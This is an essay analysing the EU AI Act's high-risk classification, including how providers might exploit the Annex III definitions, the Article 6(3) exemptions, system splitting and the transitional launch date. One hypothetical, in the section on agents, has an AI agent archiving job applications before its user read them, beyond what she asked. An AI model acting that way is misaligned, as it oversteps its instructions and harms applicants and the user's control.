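The Annex III entry on remote biometric identification covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Biometric data come from a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, but not from clothes. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that follows a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket falls outside the entry because it uses no biometric data. A system that searches camera footage for number plates, weapons or logos falls outside it for the same reason.

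The Commission gives two reasons for having the entry. Errors may discriminate, for instance by ethnicity or sex, and people who feel watched may stop exercising their rights, including the right to assemble. The first reason is weaker when a system searches for jackets, though a search for headscarves would plainly single out a religious group. The second applies almost in full. If the police follow a protester from the square to her front door by the colour of her coat, she loses much the same privacy as if they had followed her by her face, the main difference being that she can wear a different coat the next day.

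The legislators left out clothes deliberately, or at least as a direct result of choosing to build the entry around biometric data. Classification is harder when a system analyses both clothes and bodies. The European Commission treats a combination of face, height, frame, hair and eye colour, and gait as biometric when it allows unique identification. But it excludes a police tool that tracks a fleeing suspect across cameras by "clothing colour and body outline", provided the tool does not extract or match biometric features. A body outline is a physical characteristic in any ordinary sense. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission stresses that the Act defines biometric data more broadly than data-protection law does, because the data need not identify anyone uniquely.

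A provider could exploit the outline example by adding build, then height, then hair to the features its tracking software uses, and claiming at each step that the software still only describes a figure in a coat. It could also argue that software that passes a description from camera to camera has no reference database, although the Commission accepts that a database may contain one person's data. This gap comes from the Commission's example, so the Commission can close it in the final guidelines.

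The exclusion for clothes also applies only to the biometrics entry. The law-enforcement area has an entry for profiling people during criminal investigations, and profiling can include evaluating somebody's location or movements. A police tool that traces a suspect's movements over a day by her coat might therefore still be high-risk. If the owner of a shopping centre used the same tool for their own purposes, it would not fall under that entry.

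### Checking one face or searching for many

The biometrics entry deliberately excludes biometric verification, meaning one-to-one identity checks such as unlocking a phone with a face. The recitals rightly note that verification is likely to have a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with systems that can process many people without their active involvement.

In the European Commission's example, an automated border gate performs verification when it compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, the Commission considers this remote identification, so the system is high-risk.

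Its next examples are hard to reconcile with that. In one, the police set up a security perimeter in a city square during a public event and use facial recognition to check everyone who enters against a watchlist of terrorism suspects. The Commission says this is not remote identification, because notices inform visitors in advance and each must stand in a marked zone and face the sensor, which counts as active involvement. A camera used to spot banned supporters at a stadium entrance is outside the entry for the same reason. But a traveller at a border gate also steps up to a camera and looks into it.

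Active involvement does make a difference, because people know about the check and the system scans only those who want to come in. But it doesn't prevent errors, and a false match with a list of terrorism suspects is as serious in a marked zone as anywhere else. Someone with an appointment inside the zone may also have little choice about taking part.

A seller of watchlist software could therefore take its product out of the biometrics entry by designing it around a sign, a painted square and a camera at eye level, without changing the matching. The legislators wrote "without their active involvement" into the definition, and the recitals mention access to services, devices and premises. But they justified the exclusion by its minor impact, which does not describe a terrorism check well. They seem to have excluded office doors deliberately and watchlist checks by oversight.

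### The self-employed borrower

The credit entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings, not companies. Software that analyses a company's balance sheet is not on the list. This exclusion is also deliberate, because the entry is meant to protect people's access to things such as housing, electricity and loans.

A credit score for a sole trader, who runs a business without forming a company, may or may not count as an evaluation of a natural person. The European Commission says that sole traders and other self-employed people are natural persons, even in relation to their commercial activity. But it also says that a system that scores the credit of a small business owner whose business is not a legal entity does not evaluate a natural person "when it uses only business or company data".

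The example undoes most of the principle. A self-employed plumber usually owes her business debts personally, because there is no company to owe them. If a lender refuses her a loan after analysing her invoices and business account, the refusal affects her personally. A provider could drop personal data from its scoring model, describe the product as business scoring, and sell it for the same decisions about the same people. The Annex III entry depends on whose creditworthiness the system evaluates, not on the kind of data it uses, so this gap, too, comes from the guidance.

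The Commission also excludes assessments of an owner's creditworthiness when she is backing her company's loan, reasoning that the company is the main beneficiary. The company does receive the money, but the owner has to pay if the company fails, and the lender is examining her finances to find out whether she can.

The European Commission handles a similar problem better in a footnote on hiring. Software that evaluates tenders is not high-risk just because some of the bidders are self-employed, but it must not in practice select or exclude the person instead of the proposal. A buyer of freelance work therefore could not avoid the hiring entry by calling applicants "bidders". If the Commission applied the same test to credit, scoring the plumber would be a listed use whatever data the model used.

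### Fraud checks and money laundering

Legislators deliberately exempted fraud detection from Annex III's entry on credit. A typical exempt tool spots forged payslips or altered identity documents, and borrowers have little reason to object to those checks.

The European Commission leaves a system outside the credit entry if its main intended use is fraud detection, even when a lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness or establish a credit score. If the provider can't claim that main use, one listed purpose is enough to put the system on the list. The Commission regards leisure loans and premium credit cards as non-essential services, so a scoring system for those alone is not high-risk, but a system for both essential and non-essential services is. A provider that claims to serve only non-essential services has to demonstrate this to the authority.

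A company with a model that predicts which borrowers will cause losses therefore has a good reason to call it a fraud model. The model might flag people with irregular income and frequent changes of address as "anomalous", leading the lender to turn down people it might also have rejected using a credit score based on the same facts. The Commission's safeguard is that the system must mainly recognise patterns and anomalies, not assess the borrower's ability or willingness to repay. The two tasks overlap, because a person who borrows with no intention of repaying is both a fraudster and a bad credit risk. The exception is deliberate, but the Commission did not have to extend it to systems whose output becomes part of a credit score.

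The same kind of software can be high-risk or not depending on who uses it, as money-laundering checks show. The law-enforcement entries cover systems for police and similar authorities, and for private bodies acting on their behalf. In the European Commission's example, an accounting firm uses AI to meet its duty under EU law to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf, so the system is not high-risk under those entries. It could be high-risk if an authority had delegated the work to the firm or asked for its support in a specific case.

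This boundary looks deliberate. The Commission explains that the words "on behalf of" are there to stop authorities from evading the rules by outsourcing. The legislators clearly considered private firms and chose to cover only those doing an authority's work. Firms also have limited room to game this boundary, because they cannot easily hide that an authority has delegated a task to them.

The line can still leave people flagged by the software without protection under the credit entry, which covers only systems that assess creditworthiness. A bank customer might lose her account on suspicion of money laundering, and the Commission counts a bank account among essential private services. The Commission does not treat money-laundering checks as fraud detection, since other EU legislation governs them, but it leaves them outside the credit entry unless they are functionally linked to a credit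 assessment and also intended for that use. Without that link and intended use, the customer has to rely on other laws for protection.

### Safety components after the 2026 amendment

The critical-infrastructure entry covers AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the amended definition in Article 3(14), a system is a safety component if either its intended purpose is protective or its failure would be dangerous. The European Parliament and Council wrote that the old definition could extend the high-risk class further than the risk justified.

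A company may take its "pressure safety monitor" out of the first limb by renaming it a "network efficiency dashboard". The second limb still applies if a malfunction could burst a water main in a busy street, and the new Article 6(1b) reinforces that limb. The legislators deliberately gave providers control over the stated purpose, but they also foresaw that providers might use it to avoid the rules.

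The Commission's draft is weaker on this point. It came out in May, before the legislators adopted the amendment, although the Commission already knew about the planned changes. It would count a system in critical infrastructure as a safety component "only if" it performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting abnormal behaviour or triggering a safe stop. The draft does not treat dangerous failure as a separate ground. A program that adjusts water pressure purely to save energy could fail dangerously without performing any of these functions. It would be a safety component under Article 6(1b), but a provider could cite the draft to argue otherwise, unless the Commission corrects the final version.

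Providers of maintenance software might still be able to describe their products out of the list. One of the six functions is detecting worn parts that need replacing, where a missed repair could lead directly to physical harm. Yet the Commission's examples of systems outside the list include maintenance prediction for roads and for gas pipelines. It reasons that the road tool is one precaution among several, and that the pipeline's existing safety systems work independently. A provider of similar software would naturally say that its product is also one precaution among several. An inspector could check whether the other safeguards exist, but that may vary by customer.

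The European Commission narrows the entry further by requiring that the system's user be an operator that a member state has identified as critical under a separate EU directive. Because that status can be confidential, the provider may not know which of its customers have it. The Commission says that providers may choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that critical operators can demand this when they buy. A provider that prefers not to know could leave the matter to its customers. The condition leaves a gap for smaller utilities, since a faulty pressure sensor does the same damage to a street whether or not the water company is on a government's list. Still, the legislators wanted to focus on failures that endanger people on a large scale, which is a reason to concentrate on major operators.

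In comments on the product-safety route, which uses the same definition of a safety component, BSA asks the Commission to accept a statement in the contract or product documentation that nobody should rely on a system for a safety function. That would fit the first limb of the definition, but it cannot settle the second, because a disclaimer does not make a failure less dangerous. BSA also argues that a system is not a safety component if a human reviews its output and it cannot directly control anything. But some failures produce no output to review. If a leak detector misses a leak, for example, the operator gets no alarm.

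## How far can the four exemptions in Article 6(3) be stretched?

If a provider cannot describe its hiring tool in a way that keeps it off the Annex III list, it can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) instead. The exemptions depend on a system's role in a decision, so the provider can admit that the tool is for recruitment but argue that it only does the filing. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) predicted that claiming an exemption could become "an essential way to avoid the strict obligations". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) classifies the ways firms might defeat the Act's purpose without breaking it, and puts exemptions in their own tier.

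### From no exemption to four conditions

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have made every system with a listed purpose high-risk, without exemption. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, such as software for managing documents. The European Parliament wanted a listed system to be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. Providers who claimed their system posed no such risk would have had to notify an authority, which would have had three months to object. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 25 September, sets out the three positions and a compromise.

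Under the compromise, a provider could exempt a system that performed a "narrow procedural task of low complexity", that confirmed or improved an "accessory factor" in a human assessment without replacing it, or that did preparatory work. Systems that profiled people stayed high-risk. Parliament still wanted to give providers more freedom than these conditions allowed.

Consumer and digital-rights groups were already campaigning against any exemption. In BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), the European consumer organisation and 117 other groups blamed corporate lobbying for a loophole that let companies decide whether the law applied to them. The same statement, published by Amnesty International as *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, also warned that member states would interpret "high-risk" differently and that authorities would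 lack the resources to monitor self-assessments. A second open letter, Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators to ensure the AI Act*, said that public authorities could use the loophole too. The joint statement called for a return to the Commission's original rule. That would have removed the exemption but not self-assessment, since providers would still have decided whether their system's purpose was on the list.

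Negotiators failed to agree on 2 and 3 October, according to a later note from the Council of the European Union. The press then reported that Parliament's own legal office had criticised the exemptions. Schmalenberger (2023) requested public access to the document in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*. Parliament replied that no formal opinion existed, only an informal "non-paper" of 13 October, which it then published. According to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*, leading members of Parliament largely kept the exemptions despite the criticism. The three institutions had agreed on wording for Article 6 by 26 October, the date of Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

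Between the September compromise and the final law, the negotiators dropped "of low complexity", replaced the "accessory factor" with the result of any completed human activity, and added a condition for detecting patterns in decisions. All three changes favour providers. The loss of "low complexity" probably matters more now than it did in 2023, because a provider can use a large language model to copy job titles out of CVs, and the narrow-task condition does not limit how complex the system may be.

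### Is material influence a separate test?

Article 6(3) leaves open what happens when a system fulfils one of the four conditions and materially influences decisions anyway.

In paragraph 88 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that the four conditions are exhaustive and that there is no "separate or independent assessment" of risk besides them. A system can qualify even though "certain risks might remain". But the Commission also requires a narrow reading of the conditions, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They must also be read in light of the principle that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome.

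A provider's lawyer will rely on the sentence about no separate assessment and argue that the analysis ends once the product meets a condition. An authority can rely on the rest of the paragraph and ask whether the product affects who gets the job. Recital 53, which explains the exemption, gives detecting duplicate applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. But if an applicant sends a corrected CV and the tool treats it as a copy, the recruiter may reject her on the basis of the old one. The lawyer would call this an error in an exempt system, while the authority could answer that a task with such effects was never "narrow".

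The lawyer probably has the stronger argument when a system clearly meets a condition. The Commission writes that such a system "typically" has no material influence, which suggests that the legislators had already judged these tasks harmless as a group. Gasiola and colleagues likewise say the Act's risk classes rest on an abstract assessment by the legislators and the Commission. On this reading, material influence would help to interpret unclear words such as "preparatory" but would not override a condition that a system plainly meets. The alternative reading protects applicants better, but it requires the separate risk test that the Commission says does not exist.

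Having no separate test also makes one kind of gaming harder. The maker of a ranking tool cannot claim the exemption by showing that its tool is accurate, or by choosing a flattering way to calculate the probability of an unfair rejection. If the tool meets none of the four conditions, it stays high-risk. The drawback is that this also applies to harmless tools. Cabral (2025) argues in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* that a general test would have served both individuals and businesses better than a list.

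Recital 53's definition of material influence is strict if taken literally, because employers buy software in the hope that it will improve their decisions. The natural test is to compare what recruiters decide about the same applicants with and without the tool's output. If the shortlists differ in ways that chance does not explain, the tool has influenced the outcome, even if a person made every choice.

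### Narrow procedural tasks

The first condition covers a system "intended to perform a narrow procedural task". The European Commission has in mind software that sorts data into categories or changes its format, structure or presentation. A program that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for would qualify, because it uses information on the form and does not assess the child's suitability.

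A program loses the exemption when it makes a value judgement about the material. The Commission gives labels such as "useful" and "less useful", scores and rankings as examples. In its visa example, software may scan each file, turn it into searchable text, put documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. It may not hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, suggest next steps or assess anyone's credibility.

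"Procedural" is the easiest word to stretch, because a provider can make a judgement look like filing through its choice of categories. Its system might sort applications into two folders, one for applicants who meet the minimum requirements and one for those who don't. The categories are predefined and the employer wrote the requirements. The recruiter can still open both folders, though in a busy week she will open only one. The Commission would probably treat this as filtering, but the provider could use the Commission's wording about hiding documents to argue otherwise.

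The Commission also accepts that a system could qualify if it flags incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them. This is reasonable when the missing item is a signature, but a provider could program the system to treat an unexplained employment gap as missing information. A woman who spent three years caring for her father would then have to explain those years before anyone read her application.

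### Improving finished work

The second condition exempts a system only if it improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed. The European Commission stresses that the legislators chose the word "improve" over "review". The system may verify or refine the work, but it must not produce a materially different result or change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. Recital 53 gives the example of software that improves a previously drafted text. A tool that checks a human decision and offers a substantially different solution does not qualify.

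The Commission's own examples are somewhat hard to reconcile with this reading. It accepts quality-assurance tools that flag errors or contradictions in finished work. Suppose a recruiter rejects a driver for having no licence, and the tool finds the licence on page two of his CV. If the recruiter corrects her mistake, his economic position changes. Strictly, the exemption would then not cover the tool, though nobody would want the error to go unflagged. Such sympathetic cases will help a provider defend a much broader product, which "flags contradictions" in every shortlist until it matches the one the model would have produced.

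"Previously completed" is also easy to satisfy on paper. An employer could have a recruiter click through eighty CVs in ten minutes, record her choices as the completed assessment, and let the software refine them. For this condition, the draft requires a finished activity with a result but no minimum level of care.

### Patterns in past decisions

The exemption for detecting patterns, a late addition to the law, lets software do more than the other three. It covers a system that detects patterns in decisions, or departures from them, and is "not meant to replace or influence" a completed human assessment without proper human review. After such a review, a person may change the decision because of what the system found.

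The European Commission limits this exemption in several ways. The official or recruiter must first have completed every necessary step of the assessment. The software may only compare the decision with earlier ones, and must not infer criteria from them and propose a new assessment. The person who reviews the decision must consider the software's result and everything the first assessor considered. Recital 53 gives the example of a tool that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading, and the Commission adds one that checks a public administration's past eligibility decisions for consistency. The second tool would fall outside the exemption if it proposed outcomes for live cases.

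The ban on inferring criteria is hard to reconcile with how such software works. To flag a decision as unusual, a program needs an estimate of what the usual decision would have been. One common method is to train a model on old files, estimate how likely each new applicant was to be accepted, and flag the cases where the recruiter did the opposite. That estimate is a new assessment based on inferred criteria, even if the recruiter sees only a warning symbol. Either the Commission has excluded much ordinary anomaly detection from the exemption, or its ban applies only to what the software shows the user, as providers will naturally assume.

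Consistency can also be harmful. If a company has spent ten years turning down women who return from long parental leave, its first invitation to one of them deviates from the pattern. The software would flag that fair decision for review, but not the unfair ones. A careful reviewer might notice, but "not meant to" refers to the provider's intention, so a provider can prescribe a thorough review in the manual and still sell the product to an employer whose staff spend five seconds on each flag.

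### Preparatory tasks

The last condition covers "a preparatory task to an assessment" that is relevant to a listed use. According to the European Commission, the task must come before the assessment, and whether it qualifies depends on its role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision. The output may be a general input, but if it is a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case, the task is not preparatory.

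The Commission's example of a preparatory task is a system that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and internal guidelines, but never examines the claimant's case. This is an easy case, far from the excluded category of systems that make specific recommendations. Most of the products that providers will want to call preparatory fall between the two, because they work on an individual file without recommending anything.

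Recital 53 lists indexing, searching, processing and linking as preparatory tasks. "Processing" could describe nearly anything a computer does, but "searching" will probably be more useful to a provider of hiring software. A recruiter who searches a database of 4,000 CVs for "experienced nurse, Lyon" is unlikely to read every result, so their order affects whom she considers. A program that sorts them alphabetically or by date has only searched, but a model that puts the most suitable nurses first has ranked people, even if the provider calls the feature a search. The Commission would probably see a suitability score as an evaluation of the case, but its explicit warning about rankings appears under the procedural condition, not the preparatory one.

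The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a group outside industry, warned the Commission that several examples in its draft guidance could lead to inconsistent application of the Act, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

If providers abuse a condition, the Commission can delete it, which is a rather blunt remedy. The text on the European Commission's Article 6 page requires it to do so by delegated act when concrete and reliable evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. The Commission may also add or modify conditions, but only on evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. On a literal reading, it can therefore loosen or delete a condition, but evidence of abuse alone does not allow it to tighten the wording. Deletion would also affect every honest provider that relied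 on the condition, which may make the Commission slow to use it.

### How much does the profiling bar close?

A system that meets one of the conditions still loses the exemption if it profiles people. Hiring tools nearly always process personal data, because CVs contain it, so disputes over whether they profile people will be about what counts as evaluating a person.

The European Commission reads "profiling" broadly, to include putting people into categories in order to analyse or predict their ability to perform a task, their interests or their likely behaviour. That covers scoring borrowers, predicting which students will fail and ranking job applicants.

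The bar on profiling also protects people other than the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a recruitment tool looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. The tool might otherwise qualify under the pattern condition, but it profiles the recruiters and is therefore high-risk. The exemption for pattern detection is thus quite easy to lose. A tool that reports inconsistent decisions may be exempt, but it probably loses the exemption if it also reports which recruiters are inconsistent, even though a manager can often work that out from the decisions.

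Some listed uses remain largely outside the bar on exempting systems that profile people. Software that controls the pressure in a water network normally evaluates no one, and a judge's legal research tool may not either. In a customs example from the Commission, a system that assesses a consignment's risk from its route, container number and payment method evaluates goods rather than people.

The Commission has remarked that a simple classification by age, sex or height does not necessarily amount to profiling. A provider could start from this remark to argue that sorting people is not evaluating them. Its program could sort applicants by whether they hold a driving licence, then by whether they have worked as a nurse for five years, and then by whether they meet at least eight of the employer's ten requirements. At every stage, the provider would say that the employer chose the criteria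 and that the program only counts facts.

This argument is reasonable for the driving licence but weak for the eight requirements. According to the Commission, the answer depends on the purpose of the classification, and an employer that asks for eight out of ten requirements is using the count to predict who can do the job. The nurse's case is less certain, especially if the program has to decide whether two years in a care home count as nursing. A provider that wins this argument must still meet one of the four conditions, and scoring or ranking is unlikely to qualify as a narrow procedural task.

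The wording of the profiling bar is harder to game than that of the four conditions. The conditions all depend on what a system is "intended" to do, but the bar applies when a system "performs profiling", which is a question of fact. An authority could test the software and show that it evaluates applicants, whatever the provider claims in the manual. The Commission partly weakens this advantage in its draft by telling providers to ask whether the system is "intended to be used" to evaluate personal aspects. The definition of profiling does depend on a purpose, but an authority can infer that purpose from what the software does, without relying on the provider's description.

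### One recruitment tool in five versions

A company could sell any of the following five versions of a tool for handling CVs. All are for recruitment, so the company has to find an exemption or accept the high-risk duties. If it sold several as one product, the Commission would look at their combined effect on the decision.

| What the tool does | Likely class under the draft | Remaining risk to applicants |
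|---|---|---|
| Extracts the text of each CV | Exempt as a narrow procedural task | Low, though an unusual layout may make a qualification disappear |
| Removes duplicates | Exempt if it handles only identical files; doubtful if it hides near matches | Low overall, but serious for someone whose current CV vanishes |
| Summarises each CV | Open to argument | Moderate, because recruiters may never see what it leaves out |
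| Highlights "relevant" passages | Probably high-risk if a model decides what is relevant | Moderate, because recruiters may skip the rest |
| Ranks the applicants | High-risk, with no exemption | High, because a low rank may mean that nobody reads the CV |

The summary is the difficult case. If the tool copies every applicant's education, last three jobs and languages under fixed headings, it only restructures the data, and the company has a good claim to the exemption. If it writes "strong technical background but limited leadership", it evaluates a person and the profiling bar applies. Many products will do something in between, such as writing eighty neutral words about each applicant, tailored to the job advertisement. Such a summary contains no praise or blame, but the model has selected which facts to include. The Commission's draft would deny the procedural exemption to a tool that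 labelled a passage "less useful", but it does not mention leaving the passage out, which has a greater effect on the recruiter.

Whether highlighting is exempt depends on who decides what is relevant. A tool that marks the word "forklift" because the recruiter typed it runs a search and should be exempt, but a model that selects the promising passages itself makes the kind of value judgement the Commission excludes. Yet the applicant may be better off with the model's highlighting than with the summary, since the whole CV is still on the screen. The legal classes therefore don't follow the remaining risk very closely in the middle of the table.

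The maker of a tool that ranks applicants can therefore try to claim the exemption by removing the ranking and ending each summary with "meets four of the five requirements". Recruiters can then produce the ranking themselves in a minute. The Commission should treat that line as an evaluation. If the company deletes the line but lets the same model choose which facts to include, its claim to the exemption becomes much stronger, but how far the risk falls depends on how recruiters use the summaries.

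### Do recruiters keep their own judgement?

The exemption for preparatory work assumes that people will still make up their own minds. The European Commission lets providers cite the type and degree of human involvement as evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory, but adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify for the exemption. Experiments published in 2025 suggest the Commission is right to be wary of human review.

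In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and varied how strongly the AI's recommendations favoured candidates of a particular race. Participants who had no AI, or one without a racial preference, chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Having a low opinion of the recommendations did not reliably stop participants from following the bias.

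This comes close to measuring material influence directly, because the recommendations changed the participants' choices while the quality of the candidates stayed the same. However, the 90% is a maximum, not an average, and the participants were not filling real vacancies.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the Commission's own Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 professionals with relevant jobs in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

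Both experiments used explicit recommendations, which the draft excludes from the preparatory exemption. Their results support the Commission's refusal to treat a ranking as harmless just because a recruiter reads it. The experiments did not measure the effect of a neutral summary or a highlighted passage.

The AI studied in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) comes closer to doing preparatory work. In a field experiment, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions in every group. AI-led interviews still increased job offers by 12% and the number of people who started work by 18%. The interview transcripts suggest that this was because the AI drew out more information relevant to the job.

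A provider could plausibly describe such an interviewer as preparatory, because it collects information and leaves the evaluation to a person. But it changed who received an offer, so it materially influenced the outcome under the literal definition in recital 53. A provider therefore cannot assume that its software has no influence just because it recommends nothing. That influence is not proof of harm, since the interviewer seems to have helped applicants on the whole. It also seems to have helped employers, because more of the people hired were still in the job after 30 days.

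A similar experiment could settle much of the argument about summaries. A provider could give half of a group of recruiters the full CVs and the other half its summaries, then compare their shortlists. Under the draft, the written assessment for an exempt system must describe the system's intended purpose, the listed use and the condition that applies, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. It does not have to include any measurement of how the system changes decisions.

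## Can splitting a system, launching it early or leaving the use to customers avoid the duties?

A provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption for one AI system at a time. If its product does too much to qualify, the provider can try to sell it as several systems that each do very little.

### A benefits system in four parts

Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits. Suppose a company builds one for housing benefit. The program reads a claimant's form and bank statements, works out her income, compares it with the legal limit, and recommends whether the official should grant the claim. The company cannot exempt the program, because it evaluates her economic situation, which is profiling, and recommends a decision.

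The company now splits the program into four parts. One turns scanned papers into structured data, and another sorts bank transactions into fixed categories such as "wages" and "gifts". A third flags claims with missing documents, and a fourth looks up the law on income limits. Each part on its own resembles something the Commission accepts as procedural or preparatory, and none of them obviously profiles anyone. A spreadsheet, which is probably not an AI system, adds up the wages and compares the total with the limit. The claimant gets the same refusal as before. If the sorting program has misclassified a loan from her sister as wages, she may also find it harder to tell which product caused the error.

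Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, several AI systems count as one system when their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The rule is expressly meant to stop circumvention "by system design". A part that would be exempt by itself loses the exemption if the overall configuration influences key aspects of the decision. The four programs together produce the income figure on which the claim depends, so they count as one high-risk system. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports one lawyer's view that this rule is among the draft's more practically relevant clarifications.

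The Commission writes about AI systems that form part of "a more complex AI system", and the company could argue that four programs feeding an ordinary spreadsheet do not make one. This argument is weak, because the programs' joint outputs decide the benefits claim whatever software adds them up. The company could better argue that the Commission names no article of the Act that requires an authority to treat separate products as one system. The rule has to rest on the intended purpose. If the company sells the four programs as a benefits package, it plainly intends them for one use, but if it sells them under separate contracts, an authority would have to prove the common purpose from other evidence, such as a manual that explains how to connect them.

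The European Commission also makes an exception for procedural or preparatory functions linked to a high-risk system. They can stay exempt if they are "genuinely separable" from the system and do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. The Commission does not define the phrase, but one plausible test is whether officials would reach the same decisions with the function switched off. A program that books appointments for claimants would pass, while the program that turns scanned papers into data would fail because every later step uses its output.

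That result is awkward, because recital 53 gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a harmless task, and people usually extract data to use it. If feeding a high-risk system is enough to lose the exemption, a provider can rely on that example only when the data goes to a person or to software outside the high-risk system. The Commission may accept this limit to stop providers from splitting systems. But a scanning company will argue that its software only reads what the claimant wrote, and that any influence on the decision comes from the claimant.

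### Agents and their linked actions

The same problem arises with AI agents, programs that plan a series of steps and carry them out using other software. An employer might ask an agent to find five people for a warehouse. The agent opens the mailbox, reads the applications, looks for forklift certificates, drafts five invitations and puts the interviews in a calendar. Each action looks clerical, but by taking them all the agent selects people for a job.

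In its draft, the European Commission extends its rule on joint outputs to agents whose linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose", and the law firm Arthur Cox describes the extension in the same way. Elsewhere in the draft, however, the Commission denies the exemption to any listed system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning the agent's purpose. Under that wording, a tool that extracts text from job applications would lose its exemption if an agent operated it, even if the agent only filed letters. The wording is probably careless, since the same passage also cites a paragraph on a different subject.

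Neither version covers an agent that drifts into a high-risk use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes general-purpose agents that contribute to high-risk purposes although nobody deployed them for that. For example, a manager might tell an agent to clear her inbox, and the agent might archive the weaker-looking job applications before she has read them. If the provider has consistently excluded recruitment from its materials and the manager only wanted a tidy inbox, nobody intended a listed use, even though the agent has made a selection among the applicants.

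### Four firms, one decision

If one company sells all four parts of the benefits system, it is the provider of the whole. When the parts come from four firms, an authority knows from the Commission's rule what to classify but not whom to hold responsible. The Act's definition of a provider partly answers this question. A consultancy that connects the four programs and sells the result under its own name is the provider of the whole. If the benefits office connects them itself, the office is most likely the provider.

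Component makers still have some duties. Under Article 25(4), a firm that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give. But a firm can only sign such an agreement if it knows where its component has gone. The draft also classifies a component as high-risk when it forms part of such a combination. Taken literally, this rule means that a customer's later purchase could change the class of a text extractor its maker had already sold. Because a provider must classify its system before selling it, the rule makes more sense if it applies only to makers who intended their component for the combination, but that reading gives makers a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

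Schnurr uses a hospital example to show that nobody may be responsible for how linked systems work together, even when no vendor is trying to avoid its duties. Four vendors supply linked systems for surgery patients. One system estimates each patient's risk before the operation, and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The vendor of the risk estimator releases a routine update that makes it more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system may now perform worse, because its vendor validated it on the old estimates. Each system is a medical device that is high-risk anyway, so the vendors gain nothing by keeping them separate. Still, a routine update by one vendor does not oblige any of them to assess the combination.

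### Selling the first copy in time

A provider can also avoid the duties by launching early. The high-risk rules take effect for Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before then only if its design changes significantly from that date. The exclusion covers "operators", so an employer that uses an unchanged hiring tool from before that date is also free of the deployer's duties. The Act's outright bans still apply.

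According to recital 39 of the amendment, the date of the first unit of a "type and model" is the one that counts. Once the provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can sell more without additional obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. The table follows a hypothetical company that sells a program for ranking job applicants.

| Date | Event | Position under Article 111(2) |
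|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2027 | The company sells its first copy to a supermarket chain | The high-risk rules do not yet apply |
| 3 December 2027 | A competitor launches a nearly identical program | The competitor has all the high-risk duties |
| 10 January 2028 | The company sells an unchanged copy to a hotel group | No high-risk duties, because the type and model are old |
| 1 June 2029 | The company adds automatic analysis of video interviews | Probably a significant change, so all the duties apply |
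| 2 August 2030 | A city council is still using a version made for public authorities | The company and the council must comply, even if nothing has changed |

The two programs on sale in January 2028 pose the same risk to applicants, and the law treats them differently only because of 18 days. The company's program is still classified as high-risk, but the classification has no consequences. This is lawful avoidance, and the legislators knowingly allowed it. They wanted to give providers time and avoid making them certify products already in use, which is a normal aim of transitional rules. It is less normal for such a rule to have no end date, as is the case here for private customers. When the legislators postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, they also added 16 months of new products to the group that may never have to comply.

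A provider places a system on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Giving a free copy to one friendly employer in November 2027 might therefore be enough to place a system on the market. Schnurr finds it unclear whether "private previews", in which providers give selected customers an unfinished version to test, also count. Providers usually prefer that they don't, because the duties then start later, but in late 2027 they will have a good reason to want previews to count.

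The words "unit", "type" and "model" suit machines better than cloud software, where all customers use the same running program. A provider will naturally treat each new subscription as another unit of the old model, and an authority will find little reason in the recital to disagree.

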